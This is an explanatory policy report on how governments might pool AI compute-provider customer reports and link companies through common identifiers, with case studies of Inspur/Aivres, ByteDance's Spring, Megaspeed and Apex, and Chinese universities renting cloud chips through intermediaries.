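# Common identifiers for linking AI compute customers across national reports

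## What would pooled compute reports contain, and why do they need a common identifier?

Training a large AI model takes so much computing that few companies can supply it, and those companies know from their billing records who is buying. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that these suppliers check the identity of their largest customers and report some of them to a government, and in January 2024 the US government published a draft rule with similar requirements. With pooled compute reports, several countries would combine their reports and examine them as one set. This is only a proposal, and no such pool is known to exist.

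Governments would pool reports because a developer can buy computing in several countries under several company names, and each government then sees only its own part. In an invented example, regulators want to know about any training run above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and three countries receive one report each.

| Country | Customer named in the report | Operations reported | Who the customer really is |
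|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tarn Research Ltd | 4 × 10^25 | A subsidiary of the developer, Tarn AI |
| B | TR Compute | 4 × 10^25 | A trading name of Tarn Research Ltd |
| C | Osier Cloud | 4 × 10^25 | A reseller whose customer is Tarn AI |

The governments can see the first three columns but would have to find out what is in the fourth. Each report is at 40% of the threshold, but Tarn AI's combined total is 120%.

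### How the computing is counted

A training run is the process by which a model learns from data. Specialized chips in data centers carry it out by doing very large numbers of multiplications and additions, and the total count of these operations (often written FLOP, for floating-point operations) measures the size of the run. The count comes from a short formula:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × seconds of use × utilization

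*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, if the chips ran at 34% of their peak speed. On the same assumptions, each of the three Tarn contracts would take about 24,000 chips for 90 days, so none of them is a small account.

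Providers already hold most of these numbers, since they bill by the chip and the hour. But billed use gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer may also spend rented time on experiments, failed attempts or running finished models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that total use could be two to four times the computing in the training run. If the three reports counted everything billed, Tarn AI's 1.2 × 10^26 operations might include a final run of only 3 to 6 × 10^25. A pooled total above the threshold would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that a single run had exceeded the threshold.

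Lawmakers use thresholds like this because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, whereas computing can be counted in advance and tends to correlate with capability. The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 as another figure that regulatory proposals cite, and gives the EU AI Act as an example of a law with a threshold based on operations. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better training methods get the same capability from less computing, and all three papers recommend that regulators review the threshold regularly.

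The threshold also determines which reports exist to be pooled. If providers file only when a customer passes 10^26, nobody files anything on Tarn and there is nothing to pool. Egan and Heim propose that providers set internal warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, but Tarn's accounts would stay under both. A pool meant to catch a split training run (one training effort whose computing is spread over several accounts, companies, providers or countries) would therefore need a lower filing threshold, or a right to consult customer records that providers had kept but not reported.

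Heim and colleagues think it would be hard for a developer to split a training run so that every share stays below the threshold. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the computing of the last, so with a threshold slightly above current models, the developer would need more than ten capable providers. This argument is reasonable for large jumps but weaker for a run that only just crosses the threshold, as Tarn's does. It also overlooks that one provider can host several related customers, which a report would list under separate names. Egan and Heim expect providers to catch a single entity posing as several customers through ordinary fraud checks, which they think are likely already in place, but they give no evidence of how well such checks work against separately registered companies.

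### Who is who in a report

A compute provider rents out AI computing. A reseller buys it from a provider and sells it on. In the US draft rule, the customer is whoever signs for the account, which may be a subsidiary (a company that another company controls) or a shell company with little business of its own. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a corporate group. In principle, it has one or more beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The developer is the organization that directs the training run and obtains the model, and it need not be any of the companies on the contract.

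One of the worked examples in the US rule illustrates this problem. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, using machines in a third company's building. The US company would have to report the run, but the foreign company that ordered the model is the one the government wants to know about.

A pool of customer reports alone would miss developers that own their data centers, because they have no outside provider to report them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to in-house use, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its computing internal.

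### From bank customers to cloud customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. In the US version, as Egan and Heim describe it, a bank must identify its customers and their beneficial owners, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers broke larger sums into smaller ones across days and accounts. This practice is known as structuring, and Congress later addressed it in the 2001 PATRIOT Act. Customers can evade compute reporting in the same way, by splitting up a training run.

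Egan and Heim proposed that US compute providers run similar checks on customers above a threshold. For a corporate customer, providers would collect proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, and the names of directors and board members. They would also collect a "unique identifier", such as a tax identification number, which is the most relevant item here. Egan and Heim would also have providers investigate sublessors, who rent the computing onward to others. They expected little difficulty in collecting this information, since any company of that size has already given it to its bank.

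Heim and colleagues were more guarded in their 2024 study. They thought identity checks looked feasible, but they listed robustly linking cloud accounts to particular people and entities as work still to be done, partly because of split runs. They also noted that customers can fake much of the information that providers routinely collect. As a fallback, both papers point out that so few customers buy compute at this scale that officials could investigate each one thoroughly. This is a good answer within one country, but it works less well for pooled reports, where the official who notices a suspicious total may have no power to question two of the three companies that contributed to it.

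### What the United States proposed to collect

The US rule stems from two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, required the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The second, Executive Order 14110, added reports on the training of large AI models. The Department published its draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29. In an earlier consultation, commenters had told the Department that providers collect no uniform set of data before they open an account, though most require an email address and a means of payment.

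The full regulatory text, archived as AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), covers two sets of information. Providers would collect a record on every foreign customer and keep it for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. They would not send these records to the Department, only a yearly certificate describing their procedures. They would send the Department the training-run report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning of it. Of the two, only the training-run report would routinely reach a government, so only it could go straight into a pool.

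| Item | Egan and Heim's list | US draft: customer record | US draft: training-run report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | Yes | Yes, with all trading names | Yes, with all trading names |
| Place | Registered office | Main place of business; where the customer uses the service | Main place of business; where the training request originates |
| Legal basis | Proof of incorporation, legal form | Jurisdiction of organization | Jurisdiction of organization |
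| Company number | Tax number or equivalent | None | None |
| Beneficial owners | Names, birth details, nationality, home address, ID number | Names and contact details | Names, including the ultimate beneficial owner |
| Payment data | Not listed | Card, account, transaction and wallet numbers | The same |
| Email, telephone, IP addresses | Not listed as identity fields | Yes | Yes |
| The run itself | Stated purpose, general usage | Nothing | Estimated operations, start and end dates, chip model, security of the trained model |

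The row on company numbers matters most because the US draft has no field for a tax number, a company registration number or a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. The draft lists a "customer identifier", but among the payment details, next to card and account numbers. Two governments with rules modeled on this draft would have to match customers by name, address and owner. Payment data or the internet addresses used to administer the account might work better if the same bank account or office appeared in both countries. A developer that wanted to hide could change those fairly easily.

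The draft does not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, so a pool built on it would contain nothing from American providers about those customers.

The Department's request for comments drew 522 submissions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some disputed the definition of a large AI model, and some warned that honest developers would move to providers outside the United States. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advised the Department to proceed with only the customer checks for now.

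The draft was still a proposal when its status was last confirmed on March 18, 2025, more than a year after publication, when AGORA listed it as not enacted. It has also lost part of its legal basis. The training-run report came from Executive Order 14110, which Al Ramiah and colleagues were calling the "former" order by September 2025, while the customer checks rest on the 2021 order. The table is therefore best read as a record of what one government planned to ask for.

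### What the international proposals say about identity

Proposals for international oversight cover institutions in much more detail than methods for identifying customers. Egan and Heim suggest an intergovernmental body in which countries share information on risks and align their standards, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the global rules against money laundering. Heim and colleagues use the same model and want identity checks standardized across countries. They add an alternative for close allies, in which US providers would report a foreign customer to the government of the customer's home country, perhaps in exchange for information. That might ease disputes over privacy, but reports would be sorted by where the customer is based, so reports on three companies based in three countries would again go to three governments.

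Al Ramiah and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal, a worldwide regime for halting dangerous training runs in which governments or an international body would require customer checks. They say they do not assume the political will for it exists. They are specific about hardware, proposing that every advanced chip get a cryptographic identifier at the factory and an entry in a central registry. For customers, they ask providers to tie usage logs to "unique user identities" and check names against sanctions lists, but they do not specify what would make an identity unique across providers or countries.

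### Three uses for an identifier

"Linking customers" covers three different tasks, and a code that works for one may be useless for another.

The simplest link is between records of the same company. Deciding which records refer to the same real-world entity is called entity resolution. Tarn Research Ltd and TR Compute are one legal entity under two names. The trading names in the US draft would help if the customer declared them all, and a shared company number would identify the company without any comparison of spellings. A number would also make it easier to compare lists confidentially. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique by which two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In its basic form it finds only exact matches, so it would miss a company whose name was spelled differently on each list. Once the Tarn Research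 and TR Compute records are linked, the pool shows one customer at 8 × 10^25 operations, still under the threshold.

Linking companies in one group requires a separate record of who controls whom, as well as a code for each company. Tarn Research Ltd and Tarn AI are different legal entities and should have different codes, so the codes alone would not show that one controls the other. The US draft has no field for a parent company. It covers beneficial owners, defined as individuals who have substantial control or own at least 25% of the company, so an analyst would have to infer the group from people's names. Once the pool records the parent, the 8 × 10^25 operations can be attributed to Tarn AI without changing the total.

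The remaining 4 × 10^25 operations are attributed to Osier Cloud, and ownership records can't link them to Tarn AI because the two companies share only a sales contract. The provider whose compute Osier resells may not know who Osier's customers are, though Osier does. The US draft addressed this by making providers require their foreign resellers to identify their own customers and report large training runs to the provider, which would then send each report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction. Identifiers help here only if the report includes one for the reseller and one for the end customer. With Osier's code alone, an analyst would either omit Tarn AI's share or combine it with that of Osier's other customers. With both codes, the analyst can calculate Tarn AI's total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

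## How have buyers of AI computing appeared under several company names?

Tarn AI and its contractors are invented, but journalists have documented real companies in similar positions. In the four cases below, Chinese organizations obtained or traded AI hardware and computing through companies with other names. All four attracted attention because of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. None shows a developer splitting a training run to stay below a reporting threshold, so they are not evidence that developers evade compute reporting.

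### Aivres, formerly Inspur Systems

Inspur, which belongs mainly to the Chinese province of Shandong, is one of the world's largest makers of servers, the computers that fill data centers. In March 2023 the US government added Inspur Group to the Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a special license to ship to it. The government believed Inspur had sought American technology for military supercomputers. Soon afterwards, the sign outside Inspur's Silicon Valley office changed to "Aivres".

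The New York Times investigated Aivres's exports in an article that The Indian Express republished. Using shipment records, the Times and the data firm ImportGenius calculated that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was Nvidia equipment and computers containing Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The buyers were data centers and technology firms that serve large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

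Accounts differ on whether Aivres is a new company or a renamed one. The Times calls it Inspur's new US subsidiary, whereas IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* describes it as a California company formerly known as Inspur Systems, Inc. A renamed company normally remains the same legal entity and keeps its registration number, so anyone who had recorded the number could connect the two names, while a new company would get a new number. In either case, a search for "Inspur" would not find Aivres. According to IBTimes UK, court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the Inspur group. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Times that Aivres used the same servers, employees and offices as its parent.

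The Entity List applies to particular names and addresses, so the new name was only part of the difficulty. The 2023 listing did not cover an Inspur subsidiary that companies such as Intel had been selling to. The US government added some subsidiaries two years later but left out Aivres. In China, Inspur registered its main business at a different building within days of the listing. A security guard there told a Times reporter that few people worked in Inspur's office and that the company was really based in an industrial park down the street. An analyst who matched customers by name and address could have missed Inspur in both countries.

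The Times also suspected a connection between Inspur and Maginfra, a Chinese government-owned firm founded in 2025, which imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. The evidence is circumstantial, and no document records a direct link. The legal representative of Maginfra's parent has held positions at companies affiliated with Inspur subsidiaries or investment partners, and many of Maginfra's patents list inventors who have worked for Inspur. Maginfra's supplier in Malaysia also trades with several Inspur companies. These ties are enough to justify an inquiry, but they would be a weak basis for adding the two companies' computing together, because engineers change employers and suppliers have many customers.

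Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to the Times. Nvidia said it did not support diverted products and sold to well-known partners who helped it comply with export rules. It later said it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. US officials have looked into Aivres, but the Times could not determine the status of that inquiry. The trade records show large shipments to Southeast Asia but, as IBTimes UK points out, do not establish that anyone illegally moved restricted chips to China.

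Aivres sells servers and does not rent computing, so a compute provider would not report it as a customer. But a developer could rename a subsidiary just as easily. A reporting form that asks for trading names, as the US draft rule does, might miss a name the customer no longer uses.

### Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore

ByteDance rented computing in Norway through a subsidiary, which became public because the provider wanted to sell shares. The provider, a British AI cloud company called Nscale, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on September 18, 2026. In it, Nscale warned investors that a few customers brought in much of its revenue, but did not name the largest. Five days later, the Financial Times reported that Nscale's largest customer in 2025 was ByteDance, through a company called Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

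Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, traced the documents behind the story. Spring's name appears in a loan agreement that Nscale filed as an exhibit to an earlier draft of its share-offering papers. The $105 million loan, with Macquarie Bank as agent, paid for 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips (part of the Blackwell generation) at a data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement, dated June 12, 2025, with a revised version dated September 22, refers to a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. Neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance, so a reader of the filings could see that Spring had a contract for a large group of chips in Norway but needed the Financial Times to learn whose company Spring was.

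Because of Spring's link to ByteDance, the lender, Macquarie, required the provider, Nscale, to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*. Nscale also had a third party investigate both companies to check that the deal complied with the law. The lender and the provider therefore already had the information that a pool would need, but a government form with a field for the customer's name and none for its parent would not have collected it.

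The Financial Times reported the arrangement as legal, and nobody in these accounts alleges that ByteDance hid its ownership of Spring. Tom's Hardware reports that Spring paid $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. Nscale responded that new contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic would reduce Spring's share to below 20%. Tom's Hardware includes no comment from ByteDance. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer still provided 52% of revenue, about $73 million, and the prospectus does not name that customer either.

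The contract was important to Nscale but small relative to the reporting threshold. Even if each B200 matched three H100s, the Norwegian chips would equal about 6,900 H100s, or 12% of the 60,000 that Heim and colleagues estimate a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need.

ByteDance also uses Nscale's data centers in Iceland, according to a December 2026 Financial Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. In a pooled system, Norway and Iceland might each receive a report from Nscale about ByteDance. If different subsidiaries had signed for the two sites, the reports would share no customer name. The parent's identity has also had direct legal consequences since November 2026, because a new US rule depends on where a data-center customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as MeriTalk's *Commerce,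 Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* explains.

### Megaspeed and its 110 contract approvals

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing in Southeast Asia. Singapore company records show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International, took its present name in March 2023 and was acquired that November by Swiftdata, a newly incorporated company. According to Bloomberg's figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025.

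On December 1, 2026, Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with a combined value of US$13.3 billion. (The figure in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars.) *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) itemizes them. The total does not measure completed sales, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which of them the parties fulfilled.

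The recurring customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 cover 615 computing systems for $2.12 billion and 440 for $1.52 billion, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. Another entry records a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity by the end of February 2026 (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Apex also appears in other entries, including one for a project in Indonesia.

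Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought much of the hardware, and one of its main suppliers was Aivres. Some quantities in the supplier and customer contracts match:

| Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres | Megaspeed's agreements with Apex |
|---|---|
| 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, $547 million | 2,248 computing modules, $445 million |
| 249 modules with GB300 Blackwell chips, $804 million, July 2025 | 44,820 petaflops, $1.1 billion, due by February 28, 2026 |

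The match in the second row comes from dividing 44,820 by 249, which gives exactly 180. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has a peak speed of about 180 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. These matches suggest that Speedmatrix bought both sets of hardware to serve Apex, but this is an inference from the quantities, not a finding by Reuters. An analyst might use similar matches to connect contracts that have no company name in common.

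At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assume, 44,820 petaflops of capacity would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If Megaspeed delivered that capacity and one customer used all of it for a single 90-day training run, the run would exceed the 10^26 threshold. A report on the run would probably name Apex, and the reader would have to know that Apex belonged to Alibaba.

Even that might not identify the developer. Reuters could not establish who ultimately used the computing, and according to AsiaOne, the records do not show whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely or whether any hardware reached China. Apex may have been buying for Alibaba's model developers, for Alibaba's cloud customers or for someone else. Contract approvals record who agreed to pay, but identifying the user would require usage logs or Apex's customer records.

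Failing to connect companies can make a pooled total too high as well as too low. In the documents, about $300 million of the entries are cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own companies in Singapore and Malaysia. If Malaysia received a report that Speedmatrix had supplied computing to Megaspeed, and Singapore received one that Megaspeed had supplied the same computing to Apex, an analyst who added the two reports would count that computing twice.

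Reuters relied on internal papers for the details, but part of the connection was already public. Speedmatrix's corporate filings in Malaysia show that Apex holds a security interest in the company, meaning a claim on its assets if it fails to meet its obligations. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity, and took pledges over some of their assets in return. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that such prepayments were common between data-center firms and customers. Alibaba does not own Speedmatrix, so a search limited to shareholders would have missed the relationship, which was recorded in the register of debts.

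US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that Nvidia was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Speedmatrix does not fit that description very well, since it had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. Swiftdata looks more like a shell. When The Straits Times visited its registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm was using the premises. Swiftdata later moved its registration to Megaspeed's office.

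#### Megaspeed's legal position

The US Department of Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export violations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of companies it would not sell to, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person. Speedmatrix placed an $804 million order with Aivres the following month. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered it, but the timing shows why a supplier that stops selling to a company also needs to know that company's subsidiaries.

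On November 23, the Department of Commerce added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List. It saw a serious risk that they might pass restricted hardware to buyers who were not allowed to have it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. The listing reflects a judgment about risk and is not a conviction. The Department of Justice now leads a criminal investigation, but it had announced no charges against Megaspeed in its joint statement with Commerce, as The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) noted on November 27. Singapore's police have separately been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations when buying servers.

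Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export rules. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations.

Press accounts of the listing name the companies in confusing ways. The Straits Times gives the name Megaspeed International to both the Singapore company and one of its Malaysian subsidiaries. Eastern Eye calls the subsidiary PT Megaspeed International and also places it in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. A program that matches companies by name could easily treat the two as one, or assign the subsidiary to the wrong country.

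### Chinese universities and their cloud intermediaries

Older cases involved much smaller purchases. In 2024 Reuters examined more than 50 public tender documents, in which Chinese institutions state what they want to buy and who will supply it. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in the preceding year. Four of them named Amazon Web Services as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries.

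Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not export to China. It got the account through a company called Yunda Technology. Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology supplied Sichuan University with 40 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge) from the OpenAI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but did not complete the purchase.

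The largest request came from a research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which sought 500 servers with eight A100 chips each. A company in Hefei supplied them, but Reuters could not identify the cloud provider. Those 4,000 chips would have been far too few for a 10^26 training run. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have bought a negligible amount of computing. Sichuan University's tokens were for using a finished model, so its purchase would not have belonged in a report on training.

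US rules at the time restricted exports of the chips but generally did not stop Chinese customers from using them through a foreign cloud. AWS and other companies involved said they complied with US law. After Reuters asked about its services, AWS changed or removed some promotional posts on its Chinese-language platforms.

In these cases, the customer revealed the connection. If Yunda held the AWS account in its own name, AWS's records might have shown only Yunda, while the tender documents named both Yunda and the university. Public institutions in China publish tenders, but a private developer would have no reason to publish its agreement with a reseller, so investigators could not count on similar documents in other cases.

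### Renaming, subsidiaries and intermediaries

The cases involve different relationships, and the records that exposed them differ as well.

| Name in the transaction | Organization connected with it | Relationship | Where the connection appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aivres Systems | Inspur group | Renaming, with continued ownership by the group | Court filings |
| Spring (SG) | ByteDance | Subsidiary | Spring in a loan agreement; its parent in press reports |
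| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Alibaba; final users unknown | Subsidiary buying from a separate provider | Malaysian company filings and Megaspeed's internal approvals |
| Yunda Technology | Shenzhen University | Intermediary | Tender documents |
| Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Sichuan University | Intermediary | Procurement records |

One supply chain can contain several of these relationships. Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered hardware from Aivres, a renamed company, and Megaspeed agreed to provide computing to Alibaba's subsidiary. An analyst could not work out who owned Apex from Aivres's former name, or who ran programs on the machines from Apex's ownership.

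Secrecy explains only part of the difficulty. Spring and Apex are ordinary subsidiaries of well-known companies, and large companies use foreign subsidiaries for taxes, contracts and local business. But an official who sees only the name "Spring" in a report learns no more about its parent, ByteDance, than if ByteDance had hidden behind a shell company. An open subsidiary is easier to deal with afterwards because it can say who owns it when asked, while a company set up for concealment may lie. Somebody still has to ask and record the answer where other governments can use it.

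A change in Nvidia's accounts gives some idea of how much a reporting system can miss without any deception. In November 2025 Nvidia began to classify revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. According to IBTimes UK, this attributed an additional $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers with headquarters in China. Nvidia warns that a customer's headquarters may differ from the location of the end user or the destination of the equipment, so the figure does not measure computing by Chinese developers. Nvidia presumably knew where these customers had their headquarters, but its earlier published figures assigned the revenue by billing address.

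## When do several companies count as one developer?

When Nvidia switched from classifying sales by billing address to classifying them by customer headquarters, the 2024 billings it attributed to China rose by $7.9 billion, though the sales themselves were the same. Governments that pooled compute reports would have to make a similar choice about companies. They would need a rule for when several companies count as one developer to decide whether to add Tarn Research Ltd's computing to Tarn AI's, because an identifier wouldn't settle that. ByteDance's contract in Norway could go into three different national totals: the customer, Spring, is a Singapore company, the chips are in Norway, and the parent has its headquarters in China.

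### Five possible tests

Majority ownership is the simplest test. A company belongs to a group if the group holds more than half of its shares or votes. Anyone with the share register can apply the test, and two officials with the same figures will reach the same answer. But a developer can keep a company out of its group by holding 49% and giving the rest to a friendly partner.

Accounting consolidation relies on work that large companies already do, because a parent has to publish accounts for its whole group and accounting standards define which companies the group includes. Under IFRS 10, the international standard, a parent includes a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's results, gains or loses with those results, and can use its power to influence them. A majority of votes is usually enough, but contracts can be enough too. Many Chinese internet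 groups include companies that they control and profit from by contract, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in their industry. The LEI system also uses accounting consolidation to identify a company's parent. The test works less well for private groups that publish no accounts, and when two partners control a company jointly, normally neither partner consolidates it.

A broader test is based on who can control a company, whether or not they own any of it or share in its profits. Control might come from a right to appoint directors, a veto over the budget, or a license the company needs to operate. A legislator could also decide that shared control counts. This test is harder to avoid than the first two but requires more judgment. For example, Apex's security interest in Speedmatrix probably gives Apex some influence, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts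 to control.

Under the fourth test, officials trace the chain of owners to the company at the top, the ultimate parent, and find the country where it is headquartered. Headquarters are more informative than the place of incorporation, since Alibaba's ultimate parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but managed from China. However, the result is only a country, so Alibaba and ByteDance would both be listed as "China". That is enough for an export control aimed at China, but an analyst looking for one developer's training run would need the ultimate parent's name, which officials have to find anyway before they can look up its headquarters.

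The last test is who directs the training run and receives the trained model, which is how this report defines a developer. This test comes closest to what a regulator wants to know. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the contractual customer and whoever ultimately benefits from the computing. No public register records who receives a model, so a regulator would have to ask the customer, then look for contracts, staff records or usage logs to check the answer.

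### One group under all five tests

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented developer from the first section, has grown into a larger group headquartered in country D. It now obtains computing through five companies, and all of the computing described below goes into training.

- Tarn Research is a wholly owned subsidiary and used 5 × 10^25 operations.
- Fell Compute is a joint venture based in country E. Tarn AI and a local company, Brack Power, each own 50% and appoint half the board. Fell used 3 × 10^25 operations, of which 2 × 10^25 went into Tarn AI's model and the rest into a model for Brack.
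- Sedge Systems, also in country E, belongs to its two founders. Contracts let Tarn AI direct its work and take its profits. It used 3 × 10^25 operations on Tarn AI's model.
- The Carr Institute is a nonprofit laboratory in country D. Tarn AI pays 80% of its budget but has no seat on its board. Carr used 2 × 10^25 operations on a model that it designed and kept.
- Osier Cloud, the independent reseller, is based in country C. It supplied Tarn AI with 2 × 10^25 operations.

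The table shows how much of this computing each test would assign to Tarn AI, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Company | Majority ownership | Accounting consolidation | Control, including shared control | Ultimate parent's headquarters in D | Directs the run and receives the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Research | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Fell Compute | 0 | 0 | 3 | Unclear, with two equal parents | 2 |
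| Sedge Systems | 0 | 3 | 3 | Only if control by contract makes Tarn AI its parent | 3 |
| Carr Institute | 0 | 0 | Arguable | Yes, but it has no parent | 0 |
| Osier Cloud | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 2 |
| **Total for Tarn AI** | **5** | **8** | **11, or 13 with Carr** | **No total for one developer** | **12** |

Tarn AI is below a threshold of 10^26 operations under the first two tests and above it under the third and fifth. Two governments that shared all their records could still disagree about whether Tarn AI had crossed the threshold if they used different tests.

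The control test gives the right answer here partly by luck. It wrongly includes the 1 × 10^25 operations that Fell Compute used for Brack's model and leaves out the 2 × 10^25 that Tarn AI bought through Osier. With slightly different numbers, these errors could put the total on the wrong side of the threshold.

Joint ventures are awkward to assign because a small change in wording can change the result. If the ownership test said "at least 50%" instead of "more than 50%", it would assign all of Fell's computing to both Tarn AI and Brack, and an analyst who added the two developers' totals would count it twice.

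The last test treats Carr, the funded laboratory, as a separate developer because it chose its own project and kept the model. If the grant agreement had let Tarn AI choose the project and take the model, Carr's computing would belong in Tarn AI's total, even though Carr's ownership and board would be the same. A grant could also give Tarn AI a copy of the model but no say in how Carr trained it. A rule based on who directs the work and who receives the model would therefore have to specify whether one of the two is enough.

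### The Affiliates Rule

The US Department of Commerce issued its Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to extend export restrictions on listed companies, including those on the Entity List, to companies they own. Under the rule's ownership test, a foreign company is covered if one or more listed companies own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Their shares are added together, so two listed companies with 25% each would be enough.

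Indirect ownership is less obvious. Suppose company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C. Multiplying the shares gives A a stake of 30% in C:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

C is still covered if A is on the list. A owns more than half of B, so B is covered, and B owns half of C, so C is covered too. The rule applies to each link in the chain in turn and doesn't use the 30% figure.

This method makes sense because A's majority in B normally lets it decide how B votes its entire 50% of C, even though A's economic share of C is only 30%. If A instead owned 49% of B, and B owned all of C, A's multiplied stake in C would rise to 49%, but neither company would be covered through A. A pool that wanted to apply this test would need the percentage at each level of the chain, because a single figure for the ultimate owner's stake could give the wrong result.

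If the Department listed Tarn AI, the rule would cover Tarn Research and Fell Compute but not Sedge, Carr or Osier, because Tarn AI owns no shares in those three. The rule also excludes US entities, so it would not cover Inspur's American affiliate Aivres, a California company, no matter how large a stake Inspur held.

Adding listed owners' shares together makes sense for a restriction, because none of those owners is supposed to receive the goods. It is less useful for linking customers to a developer. Two owners with 25% each may be competitors, and their combined 50% stake doesn't show which of them, if either, directs a training run.

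In November 2025, the Department suspended the rule until January 10, 2027. During the suspension, a listed company's subsidiaries are not automatically subject to the same restrictions. The Department can still add subsidiaries by name, as it did with Speedmatrix.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A newer US rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies several of these ideas to rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued it as an interim final rule, which applies at once while the public can still comment. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

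The rule responds to a gap in earlier controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send such chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

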